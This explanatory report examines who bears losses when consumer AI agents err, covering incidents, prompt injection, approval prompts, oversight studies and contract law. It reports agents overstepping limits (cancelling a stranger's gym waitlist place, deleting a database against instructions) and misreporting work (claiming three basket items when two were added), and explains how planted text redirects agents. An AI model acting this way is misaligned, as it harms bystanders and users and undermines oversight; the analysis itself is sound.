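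The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place as a test, which had moved Andrew up to third. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it couldn't, and the person it had removed would have had to rejoin at the back. The gym's booking system checked whether a user was allowed to book or join a waitlist for someone else, but didn't check who was cancelling.

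Access was the decisive factor, although in this case Andrew hadn't granted it. A flaw in the gym's software let one customer cancel another's place, and Andrew could not have blocked this by changing his account settings. The software company could have, with the same kind of check it already applied to bookings. A person using the gym's website would probably never have found the flaw, but an agent that sends requests directly to the booking system can try many actions the website has no button for.

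Accounts differ on Andrew's part in the cancellation. The Next Web reports that it came before he asked to move up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places it after the request. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had invited the result by asking for something that no legitimate feature provided. Andrew is harder to blame if the agent acted before he asked. But even if he asked first, asking whether something is possible does not give an agent permission to remove another person.

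The public account of the incident rests largely on Andrew and his messages with the agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says only that the agent "allegedly" hacked the system, and the booking-software company told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, issued a notice about the case, but it cites the ABC's report and adds no separate confirmation (ASD, 2026). The notice advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to avoid giving them broad access.

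If the account is right, the stranger bore the whole loss. It may have been only a missed class, but nobody seems to have told them what happened. Fowler got a card alert and Crane could see that a database was missing, but someone who drops off a waitlist would probably assume the class was full. Andrew had the agent report the flaw to the software company, which may protect other customers but did not help the person who lost their place.

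### Text planted by an outsider

An outsider can also cause the wrong inference by putting instructions where the agent will read them, a technique called prompt injection. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page or email as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Developers train models to ignore instructions from anyone but the user, but this doesn't always work. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* gives the example of hidden text on a web page that leads an agent to reveal the user's personal data.

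An outsider who plants instructions in text that an agent reads doesn't need the user's password, because the agent is already logged in. An agent that reads email is particularly exposed, since anyone who knows the address can send it text. This makes broad access more dangerous, because a stranger might be able to use planted text to direct an agent that the user has trusted with their files and bank login.

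Suppose the agent buys the $640 ticket because someone had planted text on a travel site instructing it to ignore refund conditions. The airline's records would show the same valid login, saved card and correctly priced fare as if the agent had misread the page. To tell the two cases apart, someone would need a record of what the agent read, and the planted text may be gone by the time the user complains.

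Even with that record, fault is hard to assign. The person who planted the text is the most obvious wrongdoer, but may be anonymous or have no money. The travel site may have published the text without knowing it, for instance in a customer's review. The developer knew that agents have this weakness, but perhaps didn't know about this page. The user chose to give the agent a card. Each can point to another's failure. Whether the agent was hacked or made a mistake may also affect a refund, because a bank may treat the two cases differently.

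A user who installs an add-on for an agent may be giving a stranger's software the use of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a researcher named O'Reilly showed that an outsider could misuse the public collection of add-ons that let OpenClaw control other applications. Krebs on Security also reports that hundreds of users' OpenClaw servers were exposed online. Someone who took over a server could filter or alter the messages the user saw, so the user's memory of what the agent reported might be misleading.

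The opposite risk is that a company will blame an outsider, or the agent's autonomy, for an ordinary defect. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa, who reports the remark, notes that it is the chairman's view and not a rule. The remark doesn't describe PocketOS very well, since the agent there broke its written instructions. But it shows why a detailed record matters to both sides, and the developer or deployer will usually hold that record.

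### What the incidents cannot show

These incidents show how losses can happen but not how often. People publish stories because they are striking, and several of the people who told these had an audience or technical skills. Fowler is a technology columnist, Yue works on AI safety and Crane runs a software company. Someone whose agent bought the wrong size of printer paper has less reason to post about it, and may never find out that the agent was at fault.

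Publicity may affect whether a customer gets lost data back. Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and Railway recovered the data within days. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did, and asked in a support forum for any restore point. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. It isn't clear whether an agent was involved in that case. There may have been a technical reason why Railway could recover one volume and not the other, but a customer without Crane's audience might well have accepted that the data was gone.

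Incident databases have the same problems because they rely on published reports. The AI Incident Database has one report for the egg purchase and two for the gym case. Entries can also go out of date. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor. Its AI-generated summary of the PocketOS case, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". That matches Crane's first post, but Railway says the customer got all its data back. A researcher who added up losses from such entries would count this one as permanent.

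Calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks that people delegated, which these databases don't supply. Even with that number, the rate would depend on what share of costly mistakes the press reported. Suppose that people delegated ten million tasks in some period and the press reported five costly mistakes. If those were the only ones, the rate would be one in two million tasks. If the press reported only one in every 10,000 costly mistakes, there would have been 50,000, or one in every 200 tasks.

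The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs. That suggests agents can overstep fairly often under some conditions, but it doesn't show how often they cause losses. Testers may choose situations in which an agent is likely to break a rule, and an action they count as unauthorised might not cost a household anything.

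Developers and card issuers could probably produce better figures than the press. OpenAI could presumably count the purchases that users approve in ChatGPT Wallet, and card issuers could count the ones customers dispute. These counts would still leave out purchases that users regret but don't dispute, and harm to outsiders such as the person on the waitlist.

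## How much a user's supervision can prevent

After an agent makes a costly mistake, people usually say the user should have checked its work. Robinhood, a US brokerage, includes this responsibility in its terms. In May 2026 it began letting customers connect agents to trading accounts and a credit card. Card customers are "ultimately responsible" for what an agent buys, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, and keep "complete control" because they can approve each purchase in advance. For the trading accounts, Robinhood (2026) says that it does not supervise the agents and that customers must make sure the agents work as intended.

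An approval screen gives the user control only if it shows the problem and the user reads it. Other safeguards don't depend on the user paying attention when the mistake happens.

### What each safeguard catches

Most consumer agents stop for approval before certain actions. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does anything else hard to reverse, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. For connected apps such as email, users can choose how often ChatGPT asks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that shows the app and the proposed action. On some accounts the card also has an "Always allow" button, so a user can switch off later prompts while answering the first one.

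Other companies withhold some steps from the agent. Gemini in Chrome shows the user a plan before it starts, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and Google says Gemini may hand the final step of a payment back to the user. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases or permanently delete files or messages, whatever the user's settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In Claude in Chrome's newer side panel, an automated check approves routine actions by default, and Anthropic advises users to supervise closely when money, messages or important files are involved.

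Agents now require live supervision less often. The retired ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that made the user supervise it on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The cloud browser that replaced it can keep working after the user closes the computer. The user can still take over, but has to notice a reason to do so.

Separate accounts and spending limits work even when nobody is watching. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood's agentic accounts keep the agent's money apart from the customer's other funds, with hard spending limits and a one-tap button that shuts the agent off. ChatGPT's cloud browser also offers some separation, because it starts without the passwords and logins saved in the user's own browser. But once signed in to a site, it stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it,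 so its access tends to grow with use.

Users can also restrict what an agent may do in each account. OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent to enable only the apps a task required and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything." Its later slogan that dots are "built to handle everything" is hard to reconcile with this advice.

Undo functions mostly belong to the service where the agent acts, such as an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a few weeks.

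| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | An action the user never wanted, such as ordering eggs after a request for prices | A fault the prompt doesn't show, such as a fare's refund conditions |
| Live watching | A visible wrong turn, such as opening the wrong shop | Errors that take seconds or look normal on screen |
| Spending limit | One very large purchase, or a long series of small ones | A wrong purchase below the limit |
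| Separate account | Losses beyond the money in it | Loss of that money, and harm that isn't a payment |
| Narrow permissions | Whole kinds of action, such as deletion by an agent that can only read | Errors within the permitted access |
| Undo | Almost any mistake in that service that someone notices in time | Late discoveries, and emails that people have already read |

A $700 limit would let the $640 flight through. A $100 limit would stop it, along with the refundable ticket the user wanted.

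### When delegation pays

Let b be what the user gains when the agent succeeds, L the loss when it fails and p its success rate. Delegating the task pays on average if

pb > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(b + L).

If a successful errand saves $10 worth of time but a failure costs $150, the agent must succeed more than 150/160 = 93.75% of the time for the user to gain on average. At 90%, the user loses an average of $6 per errand, since 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $150 = −$6.

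Now add a review that costs c and catches a share d of the failures before they do harm. The expected result becomes

pb − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c.

If the review costs $2 and catches 80% of failures, the result at a 90% success rate is $9 − $3 − $2 = $4, and the break-even success rate falls to 80%. A spending limit can have a similar effect without any review. If it held the loss from each failure to $50, the agent would break even at a success rate of 83.3%.

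The review is worth its cost when (1 − p)dL is greater than c. At 90% accuracy, a $2 review prevents an average loss of $12. At 99%, it prevents only $1.20, so it is no longer worth $2 to a user who cares only about the average. If $640 were at stake, the same review would still prevent an average loss of $5.12 at 99% accuracy. This is a reason to decide what to check by how much is at stake. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant whom Goldman interviewed, similarly advises deciding in advance which tasks to delegate fully, which to review quickly and which to keep.

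The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- A caught failure still costs the user something, because the errand remains undone. Reviewers may also reject correct work.
- Averages conceal the size of the worst loss. A 10% chance of losing $150 and a 0.1% chance of losing $15,000 both average $15, but only the second could ruin a small firm.
- The user may ignore losses that fall on other people, such as the stranger removed from the gym waitlist.
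- Users rarely know p for their own errands, and agents' confidence ratings are often a poor guide to which results need checking, as Rabanser and colleagues found.
- People make mistakes too. Someone who would also have bought the wrong fare now and then loses less by delegating than the formula implies.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

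The most doubtful number in the example is d, the 80% catch rate, because experiments with real users have mostly found much lower rates.

### What people do with approval prompts

The best data on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue: people who face many approval prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of prompts at the time, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so even a careful user might approve nearly all of them.

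In an experiment described in the same announcement, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

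The testers also got worse over a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and people protecting their own work might be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them. An earlier version of the automated check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic said the check was no replacement for careful human review when the stakes were high, but the testers' reviews were mostly not careful.

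Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Some of these users have probably just changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Still, the difference suggests that people give more thought to a single question about what they want than to the fiftieth request to approve a command.

Experienced users give agents more freedom. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to intervening when something goes wrong.

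That may be partly right, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The data covers programmers, who can often restore an earlier version of a file, while someone who has bought a plane ticket may be unable to undo the purchase.

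### Experiments on checking an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, so in practice a higher d probably means a higher c. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with agents made no clear difference. Likewise, a user who knows how airlines write fare conditions may be a better reviewer than one who has only used agents for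 a year.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested tasks closer to household errands. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps. In the first study, participants asked the agent to add a pizza to an online basket and to compare the cost of annual and daily tickets to an aquarium. The pizza task failed in one of nine attempts. That participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and believed the agent's record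 that it had added three items, although the basket contained two. The aquarium task failed in ten of twelve attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

In the third study, the researchers tested a new display meant to make checking easier. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the old display. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came only from rejecting fewer correct ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The sample is small, but a clearer display may reassure people without helping them find errors.

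These catch rates can be put into the earlier example, with the agent still at 90% accuracy and each review still costing $2:

| Reviewer | Share of failures caught | Expected result per errand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no review cost) | 0% | −$6.00 |
| Testers facing a dangerous command | 13.6% | −$5.96 |
| Programmers facing a hidden defect | 39.4% | −$2.08 |
| Magentic-UI users facing a wrong answer | 54.2% | +$0.13 |
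| The reviewer assumed earlier | 80% | +$4.00 |

The rates come from different kinds of work and won't transfer exactly to shopping. Still, a user who reviews as well as the testers did comes out four cents ahead per errand compared with not reviewing. At this accuracy, a review must catch more than 53% of failures for delegation to pay.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little real control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a confusing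 situation. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on how automation had shaped that situation.

A user who approves the $640 flight could end up in a similar position. The developer could point to the recorded approval. But if the approval screen left out the refund conditions, the user could have found the mistake only by redoing part of the work they had delegated. Robinhood's phrase "complete control" is hard to defend for an approval like that.

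The comparison with pilots has limits. Pilots don't choose the design of their aircraft, whereas users of personal agents choose the task, the accounts and usually the spending limit, and benefit when things go well. Users can also remove safeguards. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, according to Anthropic. It would be odd to call users powerless when they choose to connect a card with a $20,000 limit and turn off approvals.

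Users also know things that a developer cannot. Magentic-UI assumed that the aquarium visitors did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Its makers could not have learned through testing where a particular family lived. Likewise, only the user knows whether a trip might be cancelled or which of two suppliers is the right one.

This reply is persuasive about decisions made before the task starts, but much weaker about the fiftieth approval prompt, because the developer chose how often to interrupt and may have data showing that people stop reading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic argues against rules requiring approval of every action, since they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. A developer that accepts this can't consistently treat every approval as proof that the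 user made an informed decision.

### Which precautions belong to whom

Users can realistically take precautions in advance, such as stating that a fare must be refundable, connecting only the accounts the task needs, giving the agent a card with a low limit and turning on purchase alerts. Each takes a few minutes and keeps working when the user is tired or busy. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that programmers already supervise agents partly this way, by setting limits and agreeing on a plan before the work begins. It is also reasonable to expect users to check an expensive ticket on the day of purchase, while free cancellation may still be possible. If they had to read every step of every errand, they would lose most of the reason for having an agent.

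The developer controls how often approval prompts appear and what they contain. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If prompts appeared only for those, a user would see about eight per thousand actions and might actually read them. The share is probably higher for agents that shop. Claude classified the actions and may have missed some irreversible ones. A developer can also have the approval screen show the basket and fare conditions themselves instead of the agent's summary of them.

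Stopping planted instructions is almost entirely the developer's job, because the user may never see the text. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, without extra safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached the Opus 5 model succeeded in tests. None succeeded once Anthropic added two defences that a user could not have built, which scan web content and check each action against the user's request. New attacks may succeed more often.

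Only the developer can run an agent through thousands of test bookings and discover that it skips refund conditions. The developer could also hold each email or order for a few minutes before it is sent, so that the user could cancel even where the shop doesn't allow it. In the $640 example, the user had already taken the most useful precaution by asking for a refundable fare. It was up to the developer, perhaps with the airline's help, to put the word "non-refundable" on the approval screen.

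## Whether a user is bound by a deal the agent made

The airline can probably hold the user to the $640 ticket, at least under US law. It offered the fare on published conditions and received an order from the user's account with a valid card. A court would most likely treat that order as the user's own, even though the user had asked the agent for a refundable ticket. The user's main grounds for escaping the contract are the law of mistake and statutory rights to cancel, but neither suits an ordinary plane ticket very well. Even if the user is bound by the contract, separate rules may let them recover the money from the card issuer or the developer.

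### Why the order counts as the user's

Under the law of agency, an employee who buys supplies for a company can commit the company to the purchase. An agency relationship exists, according to the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, when one party agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. That definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that courts often follow. Software can't consent to anything, so the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

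Legislatures reached a similar answer long before language models could be used to make purchases. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, in the wording of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, so the term covers both the user's agent and the airline's booking system.

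Section 14 rules out the argument that nobody intended to buy this particular ticket. Section 9 covers whose order it was. It attributes a record to a person if the record resulted from that person's act, and the drafters' official comments extend this to the acts of a machine the person uses. In their example, someone programs a computer to order goods in response to stock levels, and the computer's orders count as that person's.

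The flight is a harder case than the stockroom because the stockroom's owner set the reorder rule, whereas the user of the booking agent only gave a goal to software that a developer built. The drafters wrote that the intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. Proskauer points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want much the same thing. A developer might instead make an agent favour merchants that pay the developer, and Meta's plan to take a cut of Muse's transactions shows that such conflicts are possible. The drafters also accepted that courts might have to reconsider if programs learned to act autonomously and not just automatically.

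Even so, the user chose the agent, gave it a login and told it to buy a flight, while the airline did none of this. A conflict of interest between the user and the developer is a better reason to seek compensation from the developer than to make the airline refund the fare.

The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, upholds contracts made through electronic agents if the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it leaves other law to determine when they are.

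### UETA's rule on errors

Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some mistakes, mainly those they make themselves while using someone else's system. Suppose a person booking on an airline's website types 11 passengers instead of 1 and gets no chance to review the order. That person can cancel if they tell the airline promptly after discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and have not used or benefited from it. An airline can avoid this rule by showing a confirmation page.

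| What goes wrong | What applies |
|---|---|
| A person mistypes an order on a merchant's site, which offers no chance to correct it | Section 10 lets the person cancel, on the conditions above |
| A person makes the same slip but confirms it on a review page | The parties' contract and the law of mistake |
| An order for 100 items becomes 1,000, and the seller skipped a check that both sides had agreed to use | Section 10 lets the buyer cancel, if the buyer did use the check and the seller's check would have caught the error |
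| The user's own agent chooses the wrong fare | The parties' contract and the law of mistake, unless an agreed check applies |

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read section 10 more generously. They argue that customers can reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no means to prevent or correct an error, and that no disclaimer can take this right away. The section's wording weighs against this reading, because it covers errors an individual makes in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The official comments also expressly exclude errors by the electronic agent itself.

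Part of their argument might hold if the developer counts as the other person. A user who typed the wrong date into a developer's agent would then have made a mistake on someone else's system. But the user could cancel only the instruction to the developer, not the order the airline received. In the $640 example, the instruction was correct anyway. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the practical effects of these provisions are largely untested, and official comments don't bind courts as a statute does. A sympathetic judge could therefore stretch the section, but users can't rely on that.

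### What the merchant knew

The law of mistake has its own test. Stern and Greenwood take it from section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which lets one party escape a contract if:

- the party was mistaken about a basic assumption on which they made it;
- the mistake had a material effect that harmed them;
- they do not bear the risk of the mistake; and
- the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, i.e. extremely unfair.

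The user assumed that the fare was refundable, and losing $640 is a material harm. The airline could reply that the user predicted the agent's behavior poorly but was not mistaken about the ticket. UETA's comments help the user because they refer errors by electronic agents to the law of mistake, which implies that this law can apply to such errors.

The parties would probably argue harder about risk. People generally bear the risk of a mistake if they know their information is limited and go ahead anyway. The airline would cite the developer's warnings that agents make errors, and the user would answer that asking for a refundable fare was the sensible precaution. Stern and Greenwood suggest that these errors may be so well known that anyone who uses an agent accepts the risk. If courts agreed, the law of mistake would protect almost nobody who shops through an agent.

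The claim most likely fails because the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake. Airlines routinely sell non-refundable fares to people who want them, and nothing about this order looked odd. A court is also unlikely to find it unconscionable to enforce a standard fare. In other cases, the merchant has more warning. Proskauer imagines a user who wants two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and an agent that orders 101 two-packs. In Stern and Greenwood's example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas, and might even leave the French hotel a note about the conference in Texas. By contrast, if a user sets a limit of $100 for running shoes and the agent pays £250, the shop sees only an order for expensive shoes.

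A merchant's software may process such a note without anyone reading it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2012, in a dispute over an online flight booking, that a customer's message to an automated system means what a human recipient would reasonably take it to mean. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal instead considered what the programmer had known or believed. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, programs had traded at about 250 times the market rate. The court found that the person who wrote the program that profited had not known of any mistake, and held that the exchange should not have reversed the trades.

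Although these cases raised different legal questions, they suggest different answers for agents. If courts consider what a human reading the order would have understood, a note saying "refundable fare only" could give the airline reason to know about the user's condition even if nobody opened it. The note might make no difference if courts look at what the programmer knew. A developer could still have its agent add the user's condition to the order wherever the form has room, since this takes almost no effort and could only help the user.

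### Borrowing the rules of authority

Frankfurt Kurnit expects the rules of authority to matter more than this. Software isn't a legal representative, but courts could apply, by analogy, the rules on when a human representative can bind someone else. Actual authority covers what the user allowed, through instructions and settings or by repeatedly letting the agent do the same kind of task. Apparent authority exists if the user's own conduct leads the merchant to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A user can also ratify an unauthorised purchase by knowingly accepting its benefits.

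This approach is appealing because it takes the user's instruction seriously. The user in the example allowed the agent to buy only a refundable ticket, so the agent had no actual authority to buy this one. It seems harsh to treat the user as having agreed to something they had ruled out.

But the airline couldn't see the instruction. It saw the right login and a valid card, both supplied by the user. If the airline knew that an agent was buying, these probably gave the agent apparent authority. If it thought the user was at the keyboard, apparent authority doesn't fit, because the airline had no belief about a representative. But under the law of agency, people who act through a hidden human representative generally can't rely on private limits that the other side had no way of knowing. Many agents are probably hidden in this sense, since few of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined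 had a documented practice of identifying themselves.

Merchants have good reason to want such a rule. Suppose the $640 ticket has a refundable version that costs $790. If private instructions could undo a purchase, a traveller could ask an agent for a refundable fare, keep quiet when it bought the non-refundable one, and demand the money back only if their plans changed. They would then have a right to a refund without paying the $150 the airline charges for it. The airline couldn't tell this traveller from an honest one, even by reading their exchanges with the agent. It would probably charge everyone more or refuse to sell to agents.

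This objection is much weaker if the merchant can see the user's limit. If an agent sent the airline a verifiable statement that the user wanted only refundable fares, the airline's system could check the order against it before selling. The agent would lack apparent authority to place an order outside that limit, and the airline would have reason to know of the mistake, so the user should escape the contract on either theory. Courts may therefore rarely need to choose between the two.

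Ratification depends on what the user knew. A user who reads "non-refundable" in the confirmation email and does nothing for a month has gone some way towards accepting the ticket, unlike a user whose agent said the fare was refundable. Stern and Greenwood add that it is easier to argue that a user adopted an order if the user had a chance to review and correct it but let it stand.

The rules of authority could apply directly, rather than by analogy, if the user's representative were the developer and the software only the developer's tool. Stern and Greenwood take this possibility seriously, and a company, unlike a program, can consent and pay. Frankfurt Kurnit cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case rather than a contract case, in which a US court let job applicants sue a supplier of AI screening tools on the theory that it acted for the employers. In the $640 example, the developer's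 role would matter mainly for claims against the developer, because the airline would still have received an order that looked valid.

### Rights to cancel in Europe and the US

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason or proving a mistake. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 provide the same period. For goods, the 14 days normally run from delivery, so a user can open the parcel, find that the agent ordered the wrong headphones and send them back, though they may have to pay the postage. Since June 2026, EU law has also required traders to offer a withdrawal function on the website or app where they sell.

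The exceptions cover much of what people want agents to book. The right to withdraw doesn't apply to hotel rooms, car rentals or leisure events booked for a particular date, because a trader who has reserved the capacity may struggle to sell it again. It doesn't apply to passenger transport at all, so a European user could not use it to cancel the $640 ticket. It wouldn't have covered Fowler's eggs either, because food that spoils quickly is exempt. Businesses don't have the right, so a bakery whose agent orders too much flour has to rely on the supplier's returns policy.

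The US has no general right to cancel an online purchase, but if a customer books a flight directly with an airline at least a week before departure, the airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation for 24 hours. This rule would have protected the user in the example if the agent had reported the fare correctly.

Where no right to cancel applies, ordinary contract law decides whether the user is bound, and it varies by country. Coyle concludes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that UK consumers who authenticate a purchase must ordinarily honour it, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. This conclusion comes from payment law, but English contract law offers little more protection. If only one party is mistaken, that party can generally escape the contract only if the mistake concerns its terms and the other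 party knew or should have known of it.

Two European rules on website design give users a little protection. EU traders must label the final button to make clear that pressing it means paying, and a consumer isn't bound by the contract if the trader doesn't. This rule covers plane tickets, unlike the right to withdraw. Sites must also let customers find and correct input errors before ordering, and in the UK a customer can generally cancel if the site doesn't. Like section 10 of UETA, these rules penalise traders for badly designed checkouts, so they do little for a user whose agent made a bad choice on a well-designed one.

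### The UNCITRAL model law

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on who is treated as having taken an automated system's actions. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who used the system to take them. The ticket order would therefore be treated as the user's, as in the US.

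The model law also prevents a merchant from relying on what the user's system did if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the merchant knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The 101 two-packs of dog food might well satisfy both conditions. The $640 ticket probably fails the requirement about the merchant's knowledge, as it does under the law of mistake.

This test is simpler than asking whether anyone held a mistaken belief when a program placed the order. But as more people learn how often agents choose the wrong thing, users have a harder time arguing that they could not have expected the mistake.

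### When a site forbids agents

Some merchants don't want agents to buy from them. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. Amazon (2025) told Perplexity in a letter that undisclosed activity by agents was unauthorised and violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the appeal court put the order on hold.

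On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the order. Smith (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, held that it was probably the user, with the assistant's help, who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and not Perplexity. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

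Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", as reported in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling fits the view that an agent is the user's tool, but it does not decide who has to honour a purchase. It came at an early stage of the case and interprets the word "access" in hacking statutes. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ruling as covering agents that run on the shopper's own machine. OpenAI's dots use a browser on a cloud computer, so a court might view OpenAI's role differently.

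Smith also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has now invoked them. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rely on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that it cannot see passwords or payment methods.

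As the message shows, such terms most directly affect the customer, who may be breaking their own agreement with the shop by sending an agent to a site that forbids agents, whatever the developer's position. If the shop accepts the order and takes the money, there is usually still a sale, though the shop's terms may let it cancel the order or close the account. The customer probably can't use the ban to get a refund, because the shop wrote it to protect itself. If the shop ships the goods knowing that an agent placed the order, it may find it hard to rely on the ban later.

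United Airlines' ban on agents would make it harder for the user to undo the purchase of the $640 ticket, because the airline could argue that the user took the risk of a mistake by using a forbidden tool. United might also cancel the ticket because the user broke the ban. Whether it then had to return the $640 would depend on its own conditions and any applicable refund rules.

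## Whether a bank or card issuer must refund the money

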